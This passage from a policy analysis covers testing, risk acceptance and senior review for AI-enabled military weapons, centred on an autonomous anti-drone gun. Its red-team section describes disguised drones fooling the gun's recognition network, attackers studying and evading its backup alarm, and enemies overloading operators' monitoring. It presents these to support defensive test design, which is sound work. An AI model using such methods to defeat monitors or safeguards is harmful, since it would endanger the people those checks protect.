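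The Pentagon has a sequence for cybersecurity tests, in which testers first look for weaknesses with the developers and later attack as an enemy would. In March 2025 Bastian reported that no equivalent existed for AI, and that no organisation in the department had proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams. A programme that buys an AI red-team test should therefore ask about the team's previous work.

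**Worst case and average.** Suppose the team tries ten kinds of disguise. Nine each succeed in 1 per cent of flights, and the tenth succeeds in 90 per cent. The average is about 10 per cent, but the enemy will use the tenth. The average is still useful for judging how an unskilled opponent would fare, so testers should report the two figures separately.

SABER's score is such a mixture. Bastian defines it as 1 divided by the weighted sum of three scaled quantities: the performance the system retains under attack, the time needed to prepare the attack, and the attack's cost. With equal weights, an attack that stops the vehicle completely at the maximum time and cost scores 1.5, the same as one that slows it by only a third at two-thirds of the maximum time and cost. The score is a reasonable way to track a team's progress, but an official deciding whether to field the vehicle needs the three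 numbers separately.

A test result against an adapting enemy should expire after a fixed period, and sooner if the enemy captures a gun or changes its drones. EASA similarly expects manufacturers to assess new threats that their earlier analysis missed. The Department of Defense's cybersecurity guide mentions reviewing controls at least once a year and reauthorising a system when its risk changes. A year is too long for a weapon at the front, given that Excalibur shells lost most of their effectiveness in six weeks.

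The guide, dated 14 July 2025, is mostly advice. It does not apply retroactively to systems already in use, although the department wants organisations to follow it when updating those systems. The department recognises that AI needs to be tested in a realistic contested environment, but it sets no pass mark and accepts that there is no single answer to how much evidence is enough. Systems that lack sufficient evidence should get only a conditional authorisation, with a list of deficiencies to correct.

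**Behaviour when deceived.** Testers should assume that some deception will succeed and test how the system behaves when it does. A run-time monitor might detect that the sensors disagree and switch the gun from mode C to mode A. The enemy could then trigger that switch just before a mass attack, when one operator cannot approve every shot. The Department of Defense warns of a related attack, in which an enemy floods an AI system with inputs to increase the burden of monitoring it. The red team should therefore attack the fallback mode as well as the network.

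### Secrecy and cost

A list of successful tricks would be extremely valuable to an enemy, and realistic tests depend on intelligence about enemy methods that few reviewers may see. These are reasons to restrict the details of the tests, but not to skip them. The official who accepts the risk needs the attacker's grade, the worst result, the average and the expiry date, and can learn these without reading how each attack worked. At least one reviewer needs clearance for the full report, because otherwise nobody outside the programme can tell whether the team tried any difficult attacks.

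Secrecy also protects a widely used weapon less than it protects a laboratory design. An enemy that captures the weapon can find weaknesses that the army using it doesn't know about because it never looked for them.

This testing is expensive. BAE Systems received $3.9 million for its part in SABER, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, and Kitware, a software company, announced a $4 million contract. Together, the contracts come to about $1 million for each of the eight planned experiments, before other participants' costs. However, the money also pays for a toolkit that later tests can reuse, and the two contracts cost less than the $10 million loss that MIL-STD-882E rates as catastrophic. Spending this much on every function would be wasteful. Grading by attacker and severity limits the most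 expensive tests to functions that can kill and that a capable enemy would want to defeat.

Protecting messages can also reduce the number of devices a wireless link can support. Beuster and colleagues measured this effect on a link between factory sensors. Adding the ordinary safety codes cut the number of devices that could share a track, one of the link's parallel channels, from eight to four. Adding a cryptographic code against forgery cut it to two. The reduction came from the longer messages, as the extra computing time was negligible. If the gun's sensors were wireless, the same protection might force the designers to use fewer of them.

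A red team can never show that a system is safe, because the enemy may think of something the team did not. A failed attack is evidence of a low failure rate against that attack, but not against a different one. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists. Worst-case results can also make a machine look unduly bad if nobody measures the alternative. Human gunners fall for decoys too, so the team should test the same disguises on crews without the network.

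### Red-teaming the gun

Suppose a red team at grade 4 has three months with a gun and its network. The team flies unarmed drones at the gun, which tracks them without firing. The separate alarm for fast objects stays on throughout.

| Test | Flights | Missed by the network | Missed by the network and the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drones | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten kinds of disguise | 300 | 45 (15%) | 6 (2%) |
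| The most successful kind alone | 30 | 24 (80%) | 5 (17%) |
| The same kind, after the team has studied the alarm | 30 | 24 (80%) | 15 (50%) |

The base commander should plan for the last row, not the 2 per cent that the maker would like to quote. The alarm worked well until the team began to design its flights to avoid it, as an enemy with a captured gun would. Thirty flights give only a rough figure, with a 95 per cent confidence range of about 31 to 69 per cent, but even the lower end is too high for a base that relies on this gun alone. The commander needs a second weapon with different sensors, and the assurance case has to record that the alarm is not a sufficient safeguard against missed drones.

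With the gun unloaded, the team also tries to make it accept a friendly helicopter as a target. Suppose the network and the size check never both fail in 299 attempts. By the zero-failure rule, the gun would fire at the helicopter in fewer than 1 in 100 such encounters, provided the attempts were independent and the enemy uses only the methods the team tried. This limit is far weaker than the 1 in 10,000 required for normal encounters. The conditions of use should therefore forbid mode C while friendly helicopters are flying nearby or the sensors show signs of interference.

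The enemy could exploit that rule by interfering on purpose, so the crew has to practise defending the base in modes A and B with the sensors degraded. The results could expire after 90 days, or immediately if a gun goes missing, the maker retrains the network, or wreckage from a shot-down drone shows a disguise that the team has not tried.

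## Deciding who may clear a system and how independent the review must be

Once the tests are finished, an official has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to field the weapon. An assurance level can help determine how senior that official must be and how independent the reviewers must be from the people who built the system. A clearance rule has to set both, because a very senior official may be eager to get the weapon into service and an outside reviewer may have no power to stop it.

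### Who accepts the remaining risk

MIL-STD-882E sorts the risk that remains after all safeguards into four grades, and the Department of Defense's acquisition rules name the official who must accept risk at each grade.

| Remaining risk | Who accepts it | Written agreement from the users' representative |
|---|---|---|
| High | The service's acquisition executive, its most senior buying official | Required |
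| Serious | The programme executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes | Required |
| Medium | The programme manager | Not required |
| Low | The programme manager | Not required |

The Department began replacing programme executive officers with "portfolio acquisition executives" in November 2025, so a programme should check who now holds the authority.

Suppose the gun in mode C would shoot down a friendly helicopter once a century at one base, and that it will serve for 20 years. The chance of at least one such shot in that time is about 18 per cent. Under MIL-STD-882E, that counts as unlikely but possible, which makes the risk Serious. But if the Air Force buys 20 guns for equally busy bases, it should expect about four such shots. The standard also defines each probability level for a whole fleet, and under that definition an event that will happen several times makes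 the risk High. So the rank of the person who signs depends on whether the engineers count one gun or all of them. They should report both figures and send the decision to the more senior official.

The index affects this signature mainly when work is missing, because unfinished index 1 tasks make the software's recorded contribution to risk High. Once those tasks are complete, the remaining risk depends on the estimated probability of a mishap. If engineers rate a catastrophic mishap "improbable", the risk is only Medium, and the programme manager, who has the most to lose from a delay, can accept it alone. That rating means a probability below one in a million, which testing can hardly ever confirm.

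All three officials also work in the organisation that has to deliver the weapon. The users' representative comes from outside it, but in the gun's case would speak for the troops who defend the base, and they want the gun too. The helicopter crews bear the main risk, so a sensible programme would also ask their unit to agree in writing.

Even the separation between buyer and user may weaken. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters, and it wants the command working by October 2027. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials were to discuss acquisition powers for it with Congress by the end of December. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. A command that both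 bought and used drones could supply both the official who accepts a risk and the user representative who agrees to it. Its charter could prevent this by requiring one of the two to come from another service.

### Which weapons need senior review

Some autonomous weapons require a policy decision by senior Pentagon officials as well as the risk signature. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, sets out these rules and defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it. Modes B and C of the gun are therefore autonomous, while mode A is semi-autonomous because the operator chooses each target. A gun with all three modes counts as an autonomous weapon.

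The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines or systems that are not weapons. Among the weapons it does cover, four groups need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base, or a vehicle or ship with people on board, by attacking equipment during sudden or mass attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that attack equipment to defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles
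- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as a jammer might

With only modes A and B, the gun fits the second group because drones are equipment, the base has people on it, and an operator can stop the gun. Mode C falls outside the group because nobody supervises the shot, so a gun that includes it needs review by senior Pentagon officials. Modes B and C both have an index of 1, but the directive treats them differently because it considers who or what the weapon attacks and whether somebody supervises it, not how bad a failure would be.

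The exemption for mode B is weaker than it looks. Under the directive, the operator of a supervised weapon must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If operators need nine seconds to recognise a helicopter and the gun fires after five, it does not meet that definition. The programme should use the same timed trials to support both this exemption and its claim to control category 2.

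The directive calls for programmes to document each claim to an exemption, before development and again before fielding, but it doesn't require an outside official to agree. If a service asks, a working group of officials from the policy, legal, testing and other offices advises on whether a weapon needs review. A programme can therefore decide for itself whether its gun is exempt. Commanders have less freedom, because they need specific approval to use an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemption. The base commander could not, for example, turn the gun on people outside the fence without that approval.

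### What the officials must verify

Before formal development begins, a weapon that needs review requires approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering as an approver.

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
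|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, training and tactics allow it |
| Limits on an attack | The weapon is designed to stay within the intended time and area, or else to stop or ask the operator; the plan for its use accounts for risks to anything that is not a target | No separate check |
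| Failures | The design reduces their probability and consequences | Safety and security measures are in place, and someone watches for changes in surroundings, data or use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon in such conditions, and engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Operators | No separate check | Training is adequate, and the controls are clear |
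| AI ethics | Plans exist to follow the Department's AI principles | Use of the AI will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the review |

The directive already contains the idea of grading, since it requires testing to meet a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". However, it does not include a scale of consequences or specify how much testing each level requires. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but does not state any. A criticality index could provide the scale, and the programme's test strategy could set the number of trials and permitted failures.

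The directive's definitions also settle questions that MIL-STD-882E leaves open. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, which clearly includes shooting a helicopter because the screen showed a drone. Failures include the effects of jamming, decoys and other enemy action, so a network that misses a disguised drone has failed. Minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still doing the mission, so a gun cannot satisfy the directive by never firing.

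An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that it falls outside the original approval. There is no test for how much change is too much. For example, a maker that retrains a gun's target-recognition network every month could treat each version as a minor change, although the twelfth might behave very differently from the first. Officials could avoid this by listing in the approval which changes it covers. The list might include retraining on new images of aircraft the network already recognises, but not a new camera or a new class of target.

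In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply. But the directive does not limit how long a waiver lasts or require anyone to report it, so an exception made for an urgent need could become permanent.

### The overdue update

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that may change these rules. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. No new text seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 version is still the one to use, though an unpublished update is possible. In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without public disclosure, according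 to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried a Bloomberg report. A programme should therefore ask the policy office that receives review requests which text applies.

The memorandum gives few instructions about the update. The update must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command and fit a general policy that military AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This resembles mode B, in which a person watches and can intervene, more than mode A, in which a person approves each shot. The April doctrine also describes future systems in which AI starts actions and humans monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

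The law firm summary *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) suggests that the update could significantly change policy on autonomous warfare. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for a more modest revision of the terms because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. If the new text widens the exemptions, more weapons will reach the field without senior review, and the safety work that the index requires will matter more.

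The memorandum also bars companies from materially changing a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would stop the gun's maker from sending a newly trained network to a base that has cleared only the old one. The memorandum also required the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard testing methods for AI within 120 days, by early October. Two White House officials review the methods before any publication, so reviewers outside government may never see them.

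### The Senate's proposal

Congress may write the senior review into law, which would stop the Pentagon from ending it with a new directive. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes the draft of the annual defence policy bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June 2026. The bill would keep the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and add details that the directive lacks. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record why it selected each target. Mode C, in which nobody can stop the gun, would probably fail to meet these requirements.

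The draft would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would help people grade new weapons, because a single programme seldom has enough rare failures to learn from. The draft would bar the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not for nuclear targeting.

The bill had not become law by mid-November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a common text, amid a dispute over the size of the defence budget. Senator Tim Kaine, a member of the committee, expected Congress to settle the policy bill together with the spending bill, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. The bill lapses if Congress does not finish before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Its provisions would still have a good chance of returning,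 because they largely follow a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Reed as next in line to chair the committee now that Democrats have won the Senate.

### Who is available to review

The office best placed to give an independent opinion is shrinking. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reports to the Secretary of Defense, separately from the services that buy and use the weapons. In May 2025 Secretary Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, although the Senate draft would make it responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against an enemy who adapts.

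Even at full strength, the office would probably not review the gun. Under Directive 3000.09, it approves operational test plans for the largest acquisition programmes and for others it chooses to oversee. A cheap gun that several services buy in small batches may fall into neither group.

The GAO's October 2026 review shows a similar shortage elsewhere. According to the GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Department assigns leadership on responsible AI to its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer and leaves the work to the services and agencies. In February 2026 officials counted 378 AI projects but thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The GAO surveyed ten organisations about one project each in the summer of 2025.

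| Question | Answers from the ten |
|---|---|
| Has your office identified operational risks? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Will anyone continuously monitor the system's output after fielding? | 7 yes, 3 did not know |
| Do requirements match the Department's tenets for responsible AI? | 4 reported that they did not |
| Have you set up an oversight body, or begun to? | 9 yes |
| Have you taken steps towards oversight activities? | 7 yes |

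News accounts differ on the third answer. EconoTimes reported that none of the four projects' requirements matched the tenets, a stronger finding than KJZZ reported.

A reviewer should not take the four offices that found no risks as the safest, because an office that has looked hard will usually find some. For the gun, an empty list would be a reason to send the analysis back. The projects' own officials gave the answers and the GAO didn't test the systems, so the survey shows how offices describe their oversight but can't show whether it works.

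The central working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials at four organisations told the GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had in that period. According to Military Times, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Department's plan for responsible AI remained unfinished in April 2026. The unfinished tasks also weaken the senior review, because the officials who approve an autonomous weapon have to confirm that it is consistent with that plan.

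The GAO recommended that the Department give the council a charter and act on the unfilled posts. The Department agreed, but by late October it had done neither. Its officials told the GAO that they were unlikely to hire during a reorganisation. In August 2025 that reorganisation had moved the AI office from the Deputy Secretary to the under secretary for research and engineering. Directive 3000.09 relies on the AI office to evaluate the AI in autonomous weapons and advise the Secretary on it. The office now reports to one of the officials who approve those weapons, so it is no longer an outside reviewer. The division that promotes responsible AI also has the job of speeding up adoption. Neither fact proves that the office's advice is biased.

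### Britain's policy and the legal review of weapons

The British Ministry of Defence's policy, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (November 2024), requires more senior approval for riskier projects. Each major part of the ministry names a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and project teams assess the ethical risks of their AI. Because the policy covers AI throughout defence, a British program that only ranks targets needs such an assessment, whereas Directive 3000.09 does not cover a similar American program.

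The directive at least has a clear trigger for review, whereas the British policy depends on a judgment about ethical risk. A team that wants quick approval has a reason to rate its project's risk low, just as an American programme has a reason to argue for a milder control category. Combining the two would mean keeping the British policy's broad scope and having someone outside the project check the risk rating.

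Legal review is a separate check, and its main source in treaty law is Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. When a state that is party to the protocol studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, it must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party and the United States is not, but US policy also requires legal reviews of new weapons, and Directive 3000.09 extends them to modifications of autonomous weapons. Article 36 does not specify who must do the review, how independent they must be or whether the state must publish the result.

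A weapon's index is useful to lawyers because much of their work depends on facts that engineers supply, though it has no bearing on whether the weapon is lawful. The law forbids attacks that cannot be directed at a specific military target, so to judge the gun in mode C, a lawyer needs to know how often the network labels a helicopter hostile, in what weather, and what happens when somebody jams the radar. This evidence should be detailed at index 1 but may be only a short test report at index 4. If a targeting aid has index 4, its lawyers should ask whether someone graded it too low. Lawyers should also state the conditions under which they found a weapon lawful, so that a later change in those conditions triggers a new review.

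### A graded clearance table

Civil standards already require more independent reviewers for more critical functions. Under IEC 61508, an independent person may assess a function at safety integrity level (SIL) 1, the lowest level, while SIL 4 requires an independent organisation. For its strictest reviews, ISO 26262 requires a reviewer who does not share management, resources or release authority with the team that made the product. A reviewer who works in another office but whose bonus depends on the delivery date would not meet this requirement.

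The table below applies the same idea to the military index. It is a synthesis, and no armed force has adopted it. It assumes that the programme has done all the work its index requires and that the law permits the weapon.

| Index | Main evidence | Reviewer | Approver | Limits on the clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A short record of why the function cannot affect safety | A colleague who did not write the record | Programme manager | Only the use described |
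| 4 | A description of the use, and tests of the most dangerous errors | An engineer from outside the project | Programme manager | Named users, data and decisions; a yearly check that the use has not changed |
| 3 | Results on data the developers have never used, and a table of conditions | The service's safety office | Programme executive officer | Stated conditions of use; new tests after retraining |
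| 2 | Trials of every safeguard on the network's real mistakes, an assurance case and, where an enemy may interfere, red-team results | The safety office and a test agency that does not report to the programme | Acquisition executive, with the written agreement of users and of the people at risk | As for index 3, with an expiry date and compulsory reports of near misses |
| 1 | As for index 2, with an outside review of the training data and an analysed monitor for each catastrophic hazard | A team from outside the service, with its own access to the network, the data and the weapon | The three officials named in Directive 3000.09 | As for index 2, with named bases and modes and a named person who can suspend use |

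If the remaining risk requires a more senior signature than the index does, the more senior official should sign. A function at index 3 whose remaining risk is High would go to the acquisition executive. Reviewers should be able to raise a system's index on their own, but only the approver for the higher index should be able to lower it. Otherwise the people who benefit from a lower index could lower it themselves.

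With modes A and B, the gun would need approval from the three officials, although Directive 3000.09 exempts it. This is the largest change from present practice. It follows from the severity of the helicopter hazard, but it would also require senior approval for established defensive weapons. A practical compromise would be to let the acquisition executive clear index 1 systems that fit the defensive exemption, as long as the outside team still reviews them. A less senior official would then give approval, but the review would stay independent, and independence is the scarcer protection.

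Published proposals cover parts of this table. The assurance framework by Kapusta and colleagues suits the second column, and Cox's AI-DAL scale is closer to the first. Readiness scales instead measure how mature a technology is. The best known, developed by NASA and used by the Pentagon, has nine levels, from basic principles to proven use in missions. A gun could reach the ninth level by shooting down drones for a year at a base with no helicopters. Its labelling function would still be at index 1, and the evidence from that base would reveal little about the helicopter hazard. An approver should ask for both the readiness level and the index.

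### The case against fixed tiers

Critics rightly object that fixed tiers produce paperwork, and that reviewers who have to fill in every box may spend their time on the form instead of the weapon. A fixed boundary also treats similar systems differently. One extra safeguard can move a function from index 1 to 2, and its review from an outside team to the service's own testers. The more demanding a strict index is, the more effort programmes will put into arguing for a milder one.

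The most serious objection to outside review is delay, because people can die while a weapon is held back. Hegseth complained in January 2026 that the Pentagon's staffing and committee cycles last for months and years. Suppose that a base waiting for an anti-drone gun suffers one drone attack a month, that each attack has a 10 per cent chance of killing one person, and that the review takes two months. The delay then causes 0.2 expected deaths. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 10 chance that the unreviewed gun would shoot down a helicopter with a crew of four once a year, and that the review would find this out. Skipping the review then causes 0.4 expected deaths in the first year, so the review is worth the wait. If the attacks came every week, the delay would cause about 0.9 expected deaths and the base would be better off with the gun at once, so the rule should allow for such cases.

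The strongest argument for tiers is that there are too few reviewers to examine every project fully. Suppose a full outside review occupies three people for two months. Reviewing each of the 378 known projects in a year would take 189 reviewers. If one project in 20 is at index 1 or 2, reviewing only those would take about ten, the same as the number of posts in the division for responsible AI, most of which are unfilled. Without tiers, the Pentagon would have to choose case by case which projects get an expert's attention, and the programmes with the most powerful sponsors would be well placed to avoid review.

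The GAO adds that troops adopt a system sooner when they trust it. This is plausible, though Hawley's account of the Patriot suggests that troops may also trust a system too readily. The GAO's survey did not measure whether the projects with more oversight reached the field faster, so the argument still lacks evidence.

Tiers can reduce the part of the delay that comes from repeated reviews. If every service used the same index and evidence file, a second buyer of the gun could reuse the first buyer's review and examine only what differs at its own bases. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the Pentagon has already barred services from repeating a safety review of the same counter-drone system for the same use without a material change. The quality of the first review therefore matters more, since it won't be repeated unless something material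 changes.

Gaming is harder to prevent, because the index depends on judgments that only the programme has the information to make. The most useful measure is to have someone outside the programme assign or at least confirm the index before the developers know which tests it will require. A central office could also regrade a random sample of finished projects each year and publish how often it disagreed. If it regraded 30 systems and moved 12 to a stricter index, the service would know that its graders were too lenient. Without such a check, the service could not tell whether the number of index 1 systems was falling because designers were adding good safeguards or because programmes had learned what to write in the form to avoid that index.

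## Fielding a system before its testing is complete

An official normally clears a weapon after the programme finishes the work that its index requires, but a base under attack may not be able to wait. Showing that the gun mislabels fewer than one helicopter in 10,000 takes about 1,000 days, and many wars are shorter than that. The official can refuse the gun, clear it for full use without that evidence, or clear it for narrow use and a short time while testing continues.

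### Why war limits testing

The enemy often changes faster than testers can work. The Excalibur shell's decline in Ukraine took six weeks, and a 1,000-day test would last about 24 times as long. Testers who began with the enemy's current drones would finish by measuring the gun against models that the enemy had probably abandoned long before. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E (2024), argued in a presentation that the advantage in future conflicts will go to whichever side improves its software "most rapidly & reliably". Updates need to be reliable as well as fast, because one with a new fault can reach every gun on the same day.

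Some conditions cannot be reproduced safely in a test. The gun would probably face jamming in battle, but jamming can disrupt the radar, communications and satellite navigation of passing airliners, as Vincent (2026) explains in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*. Testers therefore cannot simply switch on strong jammers around an ordinary base. They also cannot ask a helicopter crew to fly through a real mass attack while a loaded gun selects its own targets.

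Secrecy also limits testing. Intelligence officers may know about a new enemy drone but be unable to tell the gun's maker without revealing how they found out. Testers with the right clearance could run the network on secret images and give the maker only a score, but only if someone has good images. Without them, the gun will be used against the drone in battle before anyone has tested it on that drone.

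### Delay as a risk

While testers work, drones that the gun might have stopped can kill people on the base. An official who fields a weapon early has to sign for the risk, but nobody signs for deaths during a delay, so a cautious official has a personal reason to wait. Defense Secretary Hegseth tried to change this for counter-drone weapons in a memo dated 28 September 2026. Its main rules appear in a Pentagon announcement that The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted:

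- Officials must treat delay as an operational risk. If they refuse a request, they must give reasons to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone office. If they do not act within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office.
- They must use relevant earlier approvals, test data and safety measures to speed up comparable decisions.
- They must use "interim, conditional, or time-bound approvals" when testing supports a low or manageable risk.
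- Lawyers should generally finish their review within 10 days of receiving the necessary information.

Under the memo, the Department must also cut cybersecurity approval times for tested systems from months to days or weeks. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Task Force 401 will keep a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures. This could save a lot of repeated work, particularly since the standard testing guidelines the task force adopted in March should make one service's results easier for another to use.

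ExecutiveGov describes the rule on earlier approvals as a duty to use existing documents to help commanders who face the same threat. The rule needs care with a neural network, because two bases may face the same drones but have different friendly aircraft. A clean record at a base with no helicopters is not evidence about the hazard to helicopters at a base that has them.

The announcement does not define "manageable" risk or set a maximum length for an interim approval. It requires an official who refuses approval to write down why, while one who approves need only follow the existing rules on risk acceptance, which the programme may have met with a generous estimate. Hegseth's memo does not waive those rules, and the Department says that it does not authorise compromises to the safety of the public or of service members.

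The corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance that Hegseth issued on 5 November tells officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction" and report them to the task force, according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The corrections remove a mention of a deputy general counsel who was to help coordinate fielding reviews, and they route completed legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the change. Its effect may be small, because completed reviews still go to the Department's general counsel, but the task force, which is responsible for removing delays, now handles the paperwork for one of the checks.

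A "risk of inaction" is useful to record if the official gives it a number, because without one, any delay in fielding a weapon can look dangerous.

### Ukraine's approvals

Ukraine has gone further, under much greater pressure. Its Ministry of Defence must codify, or officially approve, a weapon model before the armed forces can adopt it. In March 2026, according to UNN's *Ministry of Defense changes approach to codification and accelerates arms supply*, the government decided that a quality certificate from the maker was enough to buy drones and short-range electronic warfare equipment, with no further state inspection, so the maker alone is responsible for quality.

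A further reform in November set a limit of 10 working days for codifying a drone from its maker's documents. For electronic warfare equipment that has passed joint tests by several agencies, the limit is 10 days, and officials may not ask the maker for more paperwork. UA.News' *Ukraine has simplified the regulations governing drones, electronic warfare equipment, and explosives* adds that checking the equipment's specifications and test results remains mandatory. Together, these reforms have cut duplicate checks and the wait for the military to confirm a need.

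Ukraine's defence ministry cleared 413 types of drone in the first half of 2026, 30 per cent more than in the same months of 2025, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Ministry increases drones cleared for frontline use by nearly a third* (2026). *Innovative UAS, UGVs, and ammunition* (2026) reports that the ministry approved 1,184 new types of weapons and equipment overall, up from 765 a year earlier. That is between six and seven a day, too many for any test organisation to run long trials on each.

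Neither announcement gives the number of types that failed at the front or injured their own operators, so the counts show that Ukraine approves weapons quickly, but not how safe or effective those weapons are. Front-line use reveals faults that range testing would miss, as it did with Excalibur, but soldiers suffer the consequences, and they often cannot predict which fault a new model will have.

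The risk of fielding a system early also depends on the kind of weapon. Strike drones were the most common among the 413 types, including some that a pilot steers through a fibre-optic cable. If a strike drone fails, it is usually lost and misses its target. If a gun that picks its own targets fails near friendly aircraft, it can kill a crew. A maker's certificate may be enough for the drone, but the gun's maker can't certify how its network will behave with aircraft it has never encountered.

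### A laser at the Mexican border

In February 2026 an American homeland security agency used a Pentagon anti-drone laser near El Paso before the FAA, the civil aviation regulator, had finished its safety review. The FAA ordered a 10-day halt to all flights at El Paso's airport but lifted it after about eight hours, when the White House intervened, according to The Straits Times' *FAA, Pentagon sign agreement on deploying anti-drone laser system near Mexico*. Later that month soldiers near Fort Hancock, Texas, used the laser to destroy a drone that seemed threatening but belonged to US Customs and Border Protection.

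*After airspace snafus, Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the two agencies arranged safety tests at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, which they did only after the mistaken shot. They planned to run the tests over a single weekend in March, which was little work compared with the trouble that the government had caused by skipping them. The agencies signed an agreement on 10 April, about six weeks after the shot, and the FAA concluded that the lasers posed no increased risk to the flying public.

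According to Ryan (2026), in *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%*, the laser destroyed 11 drones over 10 days from late August, and the military reported that suspected drone activity in the Rio Grande Valley had fallen by about 75 per cent. Officials admitted that operators might simply have changed their routes. The laser also works less well in rain and damp air, so a good result in the New Mexico desert would not show that it works in humid weather near the Gulf coast.

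The FAA's finding concerns danger to passenger aircraft. It does not show that soldiers can now tell a friendly drone from a hostile one, which they failed to do at Fort Hancock. An official who relies on an earlier approval should check what it covered.

Quick reviews are becoming normal. In November, five departments agreed that the FAA would rapidly assess proposed counter-drone systems and could restrict airspace if it wanted more protection. They have not published the agreement. The Pentagon has also named four directed-energy weapons, a class that includes lasers, as the first systems to be fielded and tested at American bases under a homeland counter-drone programme (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases*).

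### A break-even for the gun

An official can compare the two risks with four numbers:

- *e* is the share of drone deaths that the gun would prevent.
- *L* is the number of people whom drones would kill each month without the gun.
- *r* is the chance each month that the gun shoots down a friendly aircraft.
- *k* is the number of people aboard that aircraft.

The gun saves *e* × *L* lives a month and costs *r* × *k*, so early fielding pays when:

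*e* × *L* > *r* × *k*

Suppose that drones kill four people a month, the gun would prevent half of those deaths, and a helicopter carries six. The gun would then save two lives a month, so 6*r* must be less than 2, and *r* must be less than one in three.

That limit is surprisingly high. A gun exactly at the limit would prevent 24 deaths a year, but it would also shoot down four helicopters and kill 24 people. Under the formula, such a gun is equivalent to having no gun, which is a reason to treat the limit as the point where fielding becomes indefensible rather than as a target.

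The limit changes greatly with the circumstances:

| Circumstances | *e* | *L* | *k* | *r* must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy attacks | 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 1 in 3 a month |
| Heavy attacks, but the gun is much less effective | 0.1 | 4 | 6 | 1 in 15 |
| Heavy attacks, with airliners carrying 150 people nearby | 0.5 | 4 | 150 | 1 in 75 |
| Occasional attacks | 0.5 | 0.1 | 6 | 1 in 120 |
| A base at home, where a deadly attack is a remote possibility | 0.5 | 0.01 | 6 | 1 in 1,200 |

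Hegseth's memo is aimed largely at bases and other sites in the United States. Many of these belong in the last row, where the tolerable risk is 400 times lower than for the base under heavy attack. The threat of a drone bombing a crowd could justify a higher value of *L*, since a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of an attack that kills 100 people gives 0.1 expected deaths a month. But the official should write that estimate down so that others can challenge it.

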